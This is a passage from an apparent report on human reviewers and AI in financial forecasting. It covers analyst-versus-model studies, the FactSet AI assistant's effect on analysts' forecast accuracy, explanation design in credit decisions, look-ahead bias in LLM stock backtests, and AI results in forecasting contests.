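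One likely reason is that someone who knows a company can judge its earnings more easily than its share price, as Kahneman and Klein's account of analysts would suggest. Managers can also steer reported earnings towards what analysts expect, which is why Cao and colleagues studied prices instead. And Ye's models used only numerical data, while the analysts could also read reports and talk to managers.

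Ye found that the analysts' chance of beating the machines fell by about half a percentage point a year between 2016 and 2022. At that pace, the analysts would keep their lead for decades, but the estimate ends in 2022, just as language models were coming into wide use.

In a preliminary draft, *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms*, Ye (2025) studied more than 200 economic shocks and found that analysts' advantage over models in forecasting earnings was greatest when a shock began, then faded as their forecasts became more biased and erratic. Early in the Covid pandemic, for instance, analysts expected a quick recovery and beat the models, but they grew too pessimistic as the crisis continued, and the models overtook them. A firm might therefore want to give its reviewers more discretion at the start of a crisis and less later, although it may be hard to know which stage the crisis has reached.

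It is less clear whether people do better when information is scarce. Ye's draft on shocks found that analysts' private knowledge was especially valuable in emerging markets, where companies disclose less. Ye's later paper found that good public data in the country where analysts lived helped them more than it helped machines. Cao and colleagues, comparing American companies, found that abundant information favoured the AI. These studies measure information differently, so they do not directly contradict one another, but a reviewer cannot assume that people do better wherever data are scarce.

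Human analysts' advantage at small companies also looks uncertain. The University of York reports on a 2026 study in which an algorithm picked companies whose earnings were likely to grow. Its top picks returned 7% to 10% a year more than its bottom picks, and it did best with cheap stocks and with small and medium-sized companies that few analysts follow. Terry College of Business' *Can AI beat your analyst?* describes a model that, on its own, did worse than analysts but did better than them once it could correct their forecasts. It improved most on forecasts for small companies, where an analyst may have no colleagues to compare notes with. An expert who knows a small company well may still beat an AI, but many small companies have no such expert.

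Language models could erode some of the human advantage because they can read the text that the earlier AI reduced to a few scores. An early test suggests they did not remove it immediately. Quartz reports that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was less accurate at predicting earnings for companies that were small, indebted, loss-making or volatile. Analysts also found small and loss-making companies harder to predict, but tended to cope better with complicated finances. Current models are much more capable, but none of these studies repeats Cao and colleagues' contest with one.

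Language models can also make analysts' knowledge more useful. In *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, Lv (2025) used them to process analysts' reports and found that the text helped predict share returns. Discussion of a company's strategy and prospects contributed the most. The effect was stronger for experienced analysts. It was also stronger for large, mature companies, in contrast to Cao and colleagues' results. An analyst may therefore contribute more by explaining a view in writing than by adjusting the final number.

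### What a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer needs to know things about companies, industries and institutions that the AI does not, such as which engineers a software firm depends on or whether a retailer's landlord is likely to renew its leases. An analyst who understands how a regulator makes decisions may foresee that it will block a merger, even if the AI has seen few similar cases.

To use this knowledge well, the reviewer must also know what information the AI has already used. Most of the AI analyst's inputs came from quarterly reports covering the previous two years. A reviewer who lowered its forecast because of last year's weak sales would probably be counting the same bad news twice. A reviewer who had just learned that a major supplier had closed would have a better reason to change the forecast.

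The reviewer should be able to name gaps in the AI's training data as well as in its latest data. Under the rules in the 2022 draft, a forecast made in 2007 would have used a model trained on data from 2004 to 2006, when American shares rose every year. A reviewer who knew this could have warned that the model had no recent training data from a falling market. That would have been a reason to trust the forecast less and take a smaller position, though it would not have shown how far prices might fall.

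Reviewers also need some skill with data. Satellite images of car parks can show how busy a retailer's shops are. Cao and colleagues found that when these images became available, analysts who covered the affected companies improved relative to the AI, but mostly at brokers that were hiring many AI specialists. Those analysts probably had more help turning the images into forecasts.

Finally, writing down their own forecast before they see the AI's may help reviewers. The German bankers moved towards their AI's ratings after seeing them, and an analyst who does the same will share more of the AI's errors. In the earlier example, if this raised the error correlation from 0.5 to 0.75 and the analyst's typical error stayed at $12, the benefit of combining the forecasts would fall from about 70 cents to less than 10 cents.

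## Analysts with an AI research assistant and too little time

The analysts in Cao and colleagues' study never saw the AI's forecasts. Brokers now give analysts AI assistants that gather evidence while the analysts are still forming a view, so they have more to check but may not have more time to do it.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studied what happened after FactSet, a company that sells financial data to brokers and investors, added an AI assistant called Mercury to its service in December 2023, at no extra cost to subscribers. Mercury answers questions in ordinary English from FactSet's databases, draws charts and assembles presentations. Two rivals later launched comparable tools, Capital IQ in November 2024 and Bloomberg in April 2025, although Bloomberg had offered AI summaries of earnings calls since January 2024.

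### What the study compared

The researchers collected reports on American companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept those that came with a new earnings forecast and whose authors had published both before and after the launch. This left 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covers. The reports came from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokers, but JPMorgan and Wells Fargo wrote about 60% of them.

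About a third of the pairs cited FactSet as a source. Xue and colleagues measured how much these pairs changed after December 2023 and subtracted the change in reports that did not cite FactSet, many of which used other data platforms. They also adjusted for the analyst, the broker, the date, and the company and year. The comparison should therefore exclude effects shared by both groups, such as a general improvement in AI tools or a bad year for one company.

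The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, list each report's sources, topics and analytical methods. Two students checked 198 passages and judged that the model had missed or misread about 3% of the sources, 11% of the topics and 9% of the methods.

### Richer reports, less accurate forecasts

After the launch, reports that cited FactSet gained about five information sources on top of the usual 19 (26%), six topics (24%) and nearly two analytical methods (21%), relative to the other reports. Part of the gain came from the reports being longer. Among reports of similar length, the increase in sources was only about half as large.

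The reports also became 3.3 percentage points more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement, compared with an average of 29%. But this result disappears when the researchers adjust month by month for differences between companies, analysts and brokers.

Accuracy still falls after that adjustment. For each forecast of a company's earnings per share, Xue and colleagues took the median error of all analysts who had forecast the same figure in the previous 90 days, subtracted the analyst's own error, and divided by the standard deviation of the forecasts. Accuracy on this measure fell by 0.157, which means the analyst's error grew by about 1.6 cents a share if the forecasts for a company have a standard deviation of 10 cents. The average forecast in the sample scored 0.435, probably in part because it was newer than the forecasts it was compared with. The fall was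 about a third of that score.

In other versions of the calculation, the fall is between about 0.10 and 0.20. In December 2025, Xue and colleagues reported that forecast errors rose by 59%, but the September 2026 results replace that figure.

### Who became less accurate

The fall came mainly from analysts who had less time or help for each forecast. Xue and colleagues divided the forecasts in three ways:

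| How the researchers divided the forecasts | Change in accuracy, more stretched analysts | Change in accuracy, less stretched analysts | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many or few companies followed | −0.174 | +0.044 | 0.029 |
| Small or large team | −0.191 | −0.020 | 0.069 |
| Two or more companies revised that day, or only one | −0.205 | −0.066 | 0.092 |

None of the changes for the less stretched analysts was distinguishable from zero. But the evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which checked only for a larger fall among stretched analysts. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, leaving none below the usual threshold of 0.05. The three comparisons also overlap, since an analyst who follows 30 companies is more likely to revise two of them on the same day.

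These analysts were often stretched. About 62% of the forecasts in the last comparison came from days when the analyst revised forecasts for at least two companies. Companies tend to report earnings in the same few weeks, which means analysts have to do much of their work at once.

Xue and colleagues argue that the assistant made information easier to find without giving analysts more attention to verify and weigh it. They point out that the FactSet reports came to contain a more contradictory mix of good and bad news, and that reports with more contradictory news had less accurate forecasts. But multiplying their two estimates suggests that this accounts for a fall of only about 0.004, or less than 3% of the total. The language model's labels of good and bad news are rough, so the true share could be larger, but contradictory evidence still looks like a small part of the problem.

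### What the machine-learning benchmark adds

To test whether the assistant had simply supplied bad information, Xue and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast the same earnings. It received 48 measures of the news in each report, 16 facts about the company, such as its past earnings and debts, and the mean and median of other analysts' recent forecasts. The researchers trained it on 70% of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

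The random forest was slightly more accurate than the analysts on average. Its accuracy on FactSet reports did not fall after the launch, even for the reports by stretched analysts. Since a program does not get tired or run out of time, this suggests that human attention was the limit.

The benchmark is less decisive than it appears. The random forest could have relied mostly on the company's accounts and the other analysts' forecasts, in which case worse information in the reports would hardly have affected it. The random splits also let it learn from later years when predicting earlier ones, a flaw Xue and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate test, good and bad news in the FactSet reports predicted the company's later earnings about as well after the launch as before, which supports their explanation more directly.

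They also considered whether analysts had rushed out AI-written reports without reading them properly. If so, the fall should have been greatest in the reports that appeared soonest after an earnings announcement, but they found no sign of this. This doesn't rule out time pressure, because an analyst can also have too little time for a report that comes out a week later.

### The main weakness

Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet, but not which analysts used Mercury. They therefore count an analyst who took one share-price chart from FactSet as exposed to the assistant, but not one who used ChatGPT all day and cited Bloomberg. FactSet said that more than 50 clients had joined its preview programme for AI products by the end of its 2024 financial year, which shows some interest but is weak evidence about these 413 teams.

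The researchers found only weak signs of AI in the writing. After the launch, sentences in FactSet reports became slightly more uniform and an AI detector flagged more of the reports, but either result could be due to chance. A third measure, how predictable the words were, showed no clear change. Analysts may still have used the assistant heavily, because they can ask it for data and write every sentence themselves.

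Random mislabelling would usually make the estimated effect too small. A bigger problem would arise if analysts began using FactSet for different kinds of work at the same time. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% before the launch to nearly 50% by late 2024, so many of the later reports that cited it might not have done so earlier. But reports that cited other data platforms showed no similar fall in accuracy. The fall also remained, at 0.100, when the researchers left out analysts who had switched and compared those who used FactSet with those who never did.

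The fall is also relative to other analysts, who may have been improving. *Has Earnings Forecast Accuracy Improved in the AI Era?* (2026) finds that forecasts became substantially more accurate from 2023 for both large and small American companies, though the timing alone does not show that AI was the reason. Analysts who cited FactSet could therefore have fallen behind their peers without getting worse.

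### Studies in which AI helped

*AI-powered Analysts*, by Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang, found that earnings forecasts were more accurate at brokers that had integrated AI more fully. The benefit was greater for analysts with less experience of the company they were forecasting, though these analysts may also be harmed most if AI keeps them from learning the work. The paper attributes much of the improvement to AI reducing analysts' optimism and decision fatigue, which is the decline in the quality of people's judgements as they make more of them.

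Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, studied the reverse situation, in which analysts lost access to ChatGPT when Italy unexpectedly banned it for about a month in 2023. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and their accuracy fell. This is good evidence that the tool had been useful, because the analysts did not choose when to give it up. But the ban was short, and some of the harm may have come from the disruption to routines built around the tool.

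*Too Much of a Good Thing?*, a preprint on the same question, reports that moderate use of AI improved accuracy while heavy use weakened the benefit. The gains were larger where information was scarce. Less skilled analysts improved, but skilled ones showed no significant change. Heavy users may differ from moderate users in other ways; for example, overworked analysts may turn to AI more often.

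These findings would be consistent if the effect depends on whether the AI removes work or adds to it. ChatGPT could summarise a long document that an analyst would otherwise have read. A broker that invests heavily in AI may also redesign jobs and hire people to maintain the tools. Mercury could also save time, but it made it easy to add more charts, industry comparisons and forecasting methods, which somebody then had to assess.

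Suppose an analyst has an hour for each forecast and spends half of it finding 20 sources and the other half reading them, at 90 seconds per source. An assistant finds 25 sources in 15 minutes. If the analyst still has the full hour, 45 minutes remain for reading, or 108 seconds per source. If the broker cuts the hour to 40 minutes so that the analyst can cover more companies, only 25 minutes remain, or 60 seconds per source. The assistant works equally well in both cases, so whether the analyst checks sources more or less thoroughly than before depends on how much time the broker allows.

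Limited attention would also explain why moderate use might help more than heavy use. The first few extra sources may fill gaps in what the analyst knows, while later ones may take time away from sources that matter more. The findings on fatigue are harder to reconcile. Kimbrough and colleagues found that AI relieved it, but the fall in Xue and colleagues' study was largest on the days when analysts should have been most tired. This could be because AI removed work in the first study and added it in the second. That is only a plausible guess, because none of the studies measured how long analysts spent checking what the AI gave them.

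The FactSet data also end in October 2024. Current assistants are much more capable and could do some of the checking themselves, for example by tracing a figure back to the company's accounts. They can also produce far more material for an analyst to read.

### How explanations direct attention

A reviewer with enough time can still check the wrong things. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons et al., 2025) reports an experiment on whether explanations help people notice when an algorithm has made a bad credit decision. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, published it in February 2025.

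They recruited 8,860 British adults online and asked them to imagine being each of five applicants for credit. Participants saw the applicant's details, the algorithm's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for each correct answer. Two of the decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals. The screens in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) show what had gone wrong:

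- In the first wrongful refusal, the algorithm had used a false record of a debt collection. Participants could catch this by comparing the explanation with the applicant's details.
- The second applicant earned £180,000 and was using 11% of their credit limit, but the algorithm refused them solely because of one debt collection in the past two years.
- The third earned £280,000, had one late payment and was using 80% of their credit limit. The algorithm ignored the income.

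Each participant received one of four explanations, assigned at random. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants and each item's source. The second listed only the data the algorithm had used, with each item's importance and effect. The third added averages and sources to the second, and the fourth also gave the exact rule, such as "refuse if there has been a debt collection".

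| Share of participants who | All available data | Data used, with importance | Plus averages and sources | Plus the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the false record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one item | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

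Showing people only the data the algorithm had used made them slightly better at spotting the false record but clearly worse at spotting bad reasoning. The explanation made no significant difference to how often participants accepted the two correct decisions, which more than 90% accepted in every group.

Belton and colleagues suggest that a false entry is easier to see in a shorter list. For the errors of reasoning, they suggest that participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its logic, not whether the logic made sense. Another, simpler possibility is that some people given the other explanations overlooked the applicant's income. Everyone could see it in the profile, but only the first explanation repeated it beside the average of £43,166.

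Adding the exact rule provides better evidence for Belton and colleagues' account, because nothing else on the screen changed. It reduced correct challenges from 71% to 59% in the second case and from 36% to 31% in the third. It also lowered detection of the false record by 2 points. Seeing exactly how the algorithm reached its answer seems to have made the answer look more reasonable.

Participants who saw more of the algorithm's logic felt more confident but performed worse overall. A bank that asked its reviewers which explanation they preferred could therefore choose the wrong one. In Choi and colleagues' pension experiment, an explanation did not detectably change how closely people followed the AI, so the effect of explanations probably depends a good deal on their content.

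The participants were consumers, and a loan officer would probably know to look at income without a reminder. But an officer who spends all day applying the bank's rules may be quick to accept a decision that follows one. Errors were also unusually common in the experiment, with three of the five decisions wrong, and participants were warned that the algorithm could make mistakes. Reviewers who rarely see an error may be less alert. The third refusal was also debatable, since a real lender might well turn down someone with a late payment who was using most of their credit limit, whatever they earned.

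### Workload and the order of checking

A firm that introduces an assistant should budget time to check its output. Checking five extra sources at 90 seconds each adds seven and a half minutes to a forecast, or 45 minutes on a day when an analyst revises forecasts for six companies. If the assistant saves more time than that, the firm can divide the saving between checking and covering more companies. It should find out whether forecasts are still as accurate before assigning the extra companies.

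Brokers can use data they mostly already have to compare each analyst's errors on days with one revision and days with several, before and after the analyst started using the assistant. If accuracy has dropped on the busy days, a second analyst could check the most important forecasts, or the team could postpone some of the less urgent reports. Xue and colleagues also recommend assistants that rank evidence and reconcile contradictions rather than give analysts an ever longer list. This would take less of an analyst's attention, but the analyst would have to trust the ranking and could miss an important item near the bottom.

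The FCA experiment suggests an order for examining evidence, though it did not test one. A reviewer could start with the facts of the case, including those the algorithm did not use, and write down a provisional answer. The reviewer could then compare the data the algorithm used with the original documents, and read the algorithm's reasoning last, with a view already formed to judge it against. For a loan, the reviewer would notice the £180,000 income before reading that a single debt collection decided the outcome.

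A reviewer without time to check everything should start with whatever could change the decision most. Suppose an AI-written note forecasts earnings of $2.00 a share. A plausible mistake in the profit margin would move the forecast by 20 cents, while one in the exchange rate would move it by 1 cent. The reviewer should check the margin first, even if it takes ten minutes that could have gone to confirming the exchange rate and a dozen other small figures.

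Software can take over some of the simpler checks, such as whether the number of debt collections in the algorithm's data matches the number in the applicant's file. More than nine in ten participants caught a mismatch there anyway. At most about half challenged the refusal that ignored a £280,000 income, so a reviewer's time is probably better spent on cases like that.

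## Testing a language model's stock forecasts

The analysts in Xue and colleagues' study used AI to gather evidence for forecasts they made themselves. In *Research*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) studied people who asked an AI about the forecast itself. The researchers had nearly 300 managers and executives predict the share price of Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry. Participants who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to one another became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

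### One stock, one month ahead

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which each participant saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterward, everyone made a second forecast. On average, ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11, while people in the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. People in the discussion groups became less likely to do so.

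The finding that ChatGPT made people more optimistic is fairly solid, because people were randomly assigned to use it. The finding about accuracy is weaker, because it depends on how the price of one share moved. For example, if both groups first forecast $140 on average, the ChatGPT users would raise their average to about $145 and the discussion groups would lower theirs to about $138. If the price ended at $130, the ChatGPT users' error would grow from $10 to about $15, while the discussion groups' would shrink to about $8. But if the price ended at $150, the same experiment would favour ChatGPT, with its users about $5 out and the discussion groups about $12.

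The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no live market data. There was no third group that reconsidered their forecasts alone, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from ChatGPT and how much from the discussion.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT expected Nvidia's past rise to continue. A larger study, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* by Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), supports this. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed shares and told it to rank them for the following week. Across 1,283 such rankings, it favoured shares that had recently risen, although in the same data these tended to fall back. When the researchers gave it ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 cases, its forecasts averaged 2.0% a month, but the shares returned an average of only 1.12%. Its forecast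 ranges should have contained the result 80% of the time but did so only 69%.

The best of several rewritten prompts reduced the extrapolation by only about 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro made similar forecasts for the market as a whole, so asking a second model would probably not have exposed the error.

### Did the model already have the answer?

Vendors often support an AI's stock forecasts with a backtest, a test on past data. Backtests of language models are especially prone to look-ahead bias, in which the model uses information from after the date of the decision.

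Suppose a vendor tests a model by giving it prices and news up to 1 March 2022 and asking which shares to buy. The model's training data run to February 2026 and include articles about how those shares did later in 2022. If the model picks shares that rose, it may be drawing on these articles rather than the supplied data, but the vendor still counts the pick as a successful forecast. When a client uses the model to forecast next month, no such articles exist, and the apparent skill may disappear.

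In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured how well large language models (LLMs) can reproduce past share price moves. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 would mean it had put them in perfect order. For periods after its training data ended in February 2026, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

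However, GPT-5.6 Luna did not forecast 2022 any better when the companies were identified. So a model may have learned the outcomes in training without using them in its forecasts, and a good backtest result does not show whether it used them. Hiding companies' names and dates reduces the problem, but a model may still recognize them from a distinctive pattern of prices.

A backtest can also let a model trade on news before it was published. If a company publishes its earnings at 4:05 pm, five minutes after the market closes, many backtests record only the headline's date and let the model trade at that day's 4 pm price. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule of buying a share for one day after good news about earnings or the company's outlook, and betting against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade. When the test used each headline only from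 the minute it was published and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

The choice of shares is another source of bias. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest American companies. Holding equal amounts of all of them would have earned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500 index, but nobody knew in 2020 which companies would be among the largest in 2026.

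The best way to avoid look-ahead bias is to record forecasts before the outcome occurs. The next best is to test the model only on dates after its training data end. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) describes StockBench, a benchmark that did this for large American companies from March to July 2025. Most of the AI agents failed to beat buying the shares and holding them. Testing only on later dates leaves very little data for a new model. If its training data ended three months ago, a bank can either test it on those three months or include earlier dates and accept some risk of look-ahead bias.

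A reviewer should ask the vendor when the model's training data end, whether the news data include publication times, and what price the backtest assumes for each trade. If the vendor cannot answer, the reviewer should give the backtest little weight.

### Did it beat the base rate and the index?

A model's forecasts can be right most of the time and still be useless. If a share rises in 58% of months, always predicting a rise will be right 58% of the time. This is the base rate, and a model that is right 57% of the time has done worse than a rule that needs no information.

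Pan, Cui and Yang (2026), in *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?*, collected 2,845 forecasts from Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports. Between May and October 2025, the tool predicted whether shares in the Nasdaq 100 index would rise or fall over the next week, month or quarter. The researchers collected the forecasts before the outcomes were known, so look-ahead bias could not have improved the results. The forecasts did no better than chance over any period, and portfolios based on them earned less than the index. The tool's outlook followed the tone and visibility of its sources, neither of which predicted returns.

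For a portfolio, the usual comparison is an index fund, but a portfolio can beat or trail an index just by taking more or less risk. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. Alpha is the part of the return that this exposure does not explain:

return above cash = alpha + beta × (market return above cash) + chance

Suppose cash earns 4%, the market returns 12%, and an AI's portfolio with a beta of 0.5 returns 9%. The cash rate and market exposure together account for 4% + 0.5 × (12% − 4%) = 8%, and the remaining 1% is alpha or luck. A client could have earned the 8% by putting half the money in an index fund and half in cash, so only the remaining 1% could justify paying for the AI's stock picks.

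Wang's benchmark, from November 2026, also adjusts for leanings towards small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Wang ran six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta a total of 91 times through three periods. Every fifth trading day, a model saw prices, market indicators and news for the 56 companies and decided what to buy and sell. These are the returns when names and dates were hidden:

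| Period | S&P 500 fund | Average returns of the six models | Simple trend-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% |
| 2022 falling market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% |
| January to November 2026, rising market | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% |

All six models beat the index in 2022, but they held only 44% of their money in shares on average that year, so they had less to lose. Wang adjusted for such exposures and found no run whose remaining return, or alpha, was clearly different from zero. A year of returns is so noisy that a single run's alpha would need to be about 14% to stand out. The average alpha over all runs is better evidence, and it was −2.3% a year, with a plausible range from −4.7% to +0.1%.

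Wang also replaced the share in each decision with a random one from the same industry sector. If the models had no skill, their real decisions would rank, on average, at the 50th percentile of these random versions. They ranked at the 54th percentile, and the models' whole portfolios, tested in a similar way, ranked at the 48th. The models that traded regularly tended to buy shares with the most positive news, much as Gemini's outlook followed its sources. But positive news had almost no relation to returns over the following week, and removing the headlines made no clear difference to returns in tests with two of the models.

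These were small and mid-sized models with one general prompt and no tools. A stronger model, or one with private data, might do better. The models did follow instructions well. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or risky markets, it cut its shareholdings by about 30 percentage points on average. A firm could therefore use such an agent to carry out a strategy it has already shown to work.

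### Was the test long and varied enough?

Nguyen and Pham surveyed 12 trading systems in which several AI agents work together in roles such as analyst, trader and risk manager, along with two single-agent systems. One of the 12, TradingAgents, reported returns of 23% to 27% and Sharpe ratios between 5.6 and 8.2. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above cash divided by its volatility, and sustaining even 2 for many years would be exceptional. But the test covered only Apple, Alphabet and Amazon from January to March 2024, when these shares were rallying. Nguyen and Pham point out that following the trend could have produced such figures.

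Comparing an AI agent's returns with those from simply holding the shares matters even in a live test, where look-ahead bias is impossible. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a live 2025 test in which AI agents traded Tesla shares for two months. The agent with the best Sharpe ratio used GPT-4.1 and returned 40.83%, while holding the shares would have returned 46.88%. The agent's Sharpe ratio was slightly higher, at 6.47 against 6.00, so its returns were lower but steadier. Tesla's share price soared during those two months, so the test gives little evidence of how the agent would perform in a fall.

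Small changes to a test can also reverse the result. FinMem, a single-agent system, had a reported gain of 23% on Microsoft shares. When other researchers used slightly different dates and included trading costs, it lost 22%. Trading costs reduce returns most for systems that trade often. If buying and selling a share costs a total of 0.1% of its value, and a system replaces its whole portfolio every day, the costs add up to about 25% of the portfolio's value a year.

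Nguyen and Pham recommend testing on data from after the model's training ends, choosing from the shares that were in the index at the time, reporting results for several separate periods, deducting costs, and covering more than one market regime. None of the systems whose results they could score met more than two of these standards.

Waiting for a longer record is often impractical. In Wang's benchmark, the typical standard error of alpha after one year was 7.2 percentage points, and a longer test divides that error by the square root of the number of years. Suppose a model has a true alpha of 3% a year, which would be valuable. For 3% to be twice the standard error, the test would have to last (2 × 7.2 / 3)² years, or about 23, and few firms would keep the same model for that long.

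A reviewer can learn faster from a model's individual decisions, because there are many more of them. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales by how the share did against the index over the next five trading days. On average they were 0.10% behind, a difference that could be due to chance. Decisions made on the same day are not independent, because one piece of economic news can move all the shares.

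Firms should also run each test more than once. When Wang changed only the random settings, two runs of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a firm that ran each model once could easily choose the wrong one.

Even a long test can mislead a reviewer if it covers only one kind of market, because caution that improves returns when prices fall can reduce them when prices rebound. In a smaller experiment with nine shares and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to always keep 30% of its money in cash. This improved its return by 11.9 points in the falling market of 2022 but reduced it by 21.4 points in 2020, when prices rebounded quickly. Caution also reduced the models' returns in the main benchmark in 2020. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its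 low in March, and still only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

### Do the figures and reasons hold up?

A reviewer can examine the working behind a forecast before the outcome is known. In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) studied which signs in a model's working are associated with accurate forecasts. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the text and accounts from 7,114 earnings announcements by 1,000 companies. About half of the announcements were published after the model's training data ended in April 2023. For each announcement, the model picked the three most useful sentences and three financial measures. It also forecast earnings per share a year ahead and gave its confidence.

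The forecasts were more accurate when the model chose measures that human analysts also emphasised for that company. The average error was 11.7% of the share price when they had no measures in common and 6.1% when they had all three in common. Accuracy was also higher when the model chose clearly written sentences, and lower when it chose negative ones.

Li and colleagues combined these signs and the model's confidence into a score from 0 to 7. The average error fell from about 13% of the share price at the lowest scores to 3% at the highest. A reviewer could use a score like this to decide which forecasts to check first. But the researchers tested the score on the same forecasts they had used to find the signs, so it may work less well on new ones. Large companies that many analysts follow are also easier to forecast, and adjusting for this removed about two-thirds of the link between shared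 measures and accuracy. One of the seven points is for choosing positive sentences, which could be unhelpful just before a recession.

The model's confidence tended to be higher when the other signs were good. It still deserves some caution, because it did not drop for announcements made after the training data ended, even though the forecasts became less accurate. The forecasts gave the right direction for earnings only 49.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the analysts. The patterns were similar with GPT-4o, but current models may have different weaknesses.

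A model's stated reasons can also be a poor guide to what produced its recommendation. In Wang's tests, the models gave news as their reason for 29% of decisions. They sold 31.4% of the shares they held that had just had bad news. When Wang hid the headlines, they still sold 31.2% of such shares, probably because the prices had already fallen. A reviewer with access to the model can check a recommendation in a similar way, by removing the information it cited and asking again. If the recommendation stays the same, that information probably had little effect on it.

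### AI in forecasting contests

Teams of AI systems can forecast about as well as teams of professional forecasters on questions about world events, politics and business, according to comparisons by the forecasting website Metaculus. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question that summer, which is effectively a tie (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every AI system.

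Results were similar on ForecastBench, another contest. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on adjusting for differences between old and new questions. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that on 20 August 2026 an AI system was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

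Some ForecastBench questions use data from Yahoo Finance. But the published scores combine these with questions about conflicts, economic statistics and Wikipedia, so they do not show how well AI predicts share prices.

### Why share prices may be harder

An AI can match the best human forecasters and still not make money, because an investor's forecast has to be more accurate than the one implied by the market price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a central bank cuts interest rates, and the true chance of a cut is 90%. A forecaster who says 90% has done as well as anyone can, but if the contract costs 90 cents, buying it earns nothing on average.

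*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) applied this stricter test to ForecastBench. Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see a recent market price before they answer. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than that price, and none was clearly more accurate after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were Cassi's AI system and the median superforecaster, so the market price was about as hard to beat for the best people as for the best AI.

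Kahneman and Klein similarly distinguished judging a company's prospects from judging whether its shares are underpriced. Share prices are also noisy, so even a real advantage takes a long time to detect.

Some evidence suggests that language models can find such an advantage. At a seminar described in the ESSEC-Amundi Chair's *LLMs Limits in Finance* (2025), Lopez-Lira presented research with Tang in which ChatGPT's reading of news headlines predicted share price movements. Wang found a weak version of this effect, with a statistically significant correlation of 0.021 between GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headline tone and the next day's returns. But an investor using the ratings would have had to replace 82% of the top-rated shares every day, and a cost of just 0.027% per purchase or sale would have wiped out the gain. The effect may be more useful for small companies, whose share prices tend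 to react to news more slowly, but Wang tested only large ones.

The contests and the stock tests also used different kinds of AI. Cassi's system searches for recent information, breaks each question into parts and combines several models, while Wang's agents made each decision from a single prompt. None of these studies tested a leading contest system on a stock benchmark, so part of the gap may come from how much work went into building the systems.

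The reviewer faces the same market price as the AI. If an AI's stock picks have shown no alpha, the reviewer has a good reason to reject a trade it recommends, but that does not make the reviewer's own favourite share a better choice. Unless the reviewer has a tested record of beating the index, the sensible alternative is usually an index fund or no trade.

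## The quantitative fund losses of August 2007

The quantitative funds that lost heavily in the second week of August 2007 had some of the best records in the industry, whereas none of the AI stock-pickers in Wang's tests had shown a clear ability to beat the market. Quantitative funds rely mainly on statistical models to choose their trades. Over three days, many of them suffered losses to which their models assigned almost no probability, and managers had to decide within hours whether to keep following the models. Most of the losses reversed that Friday.

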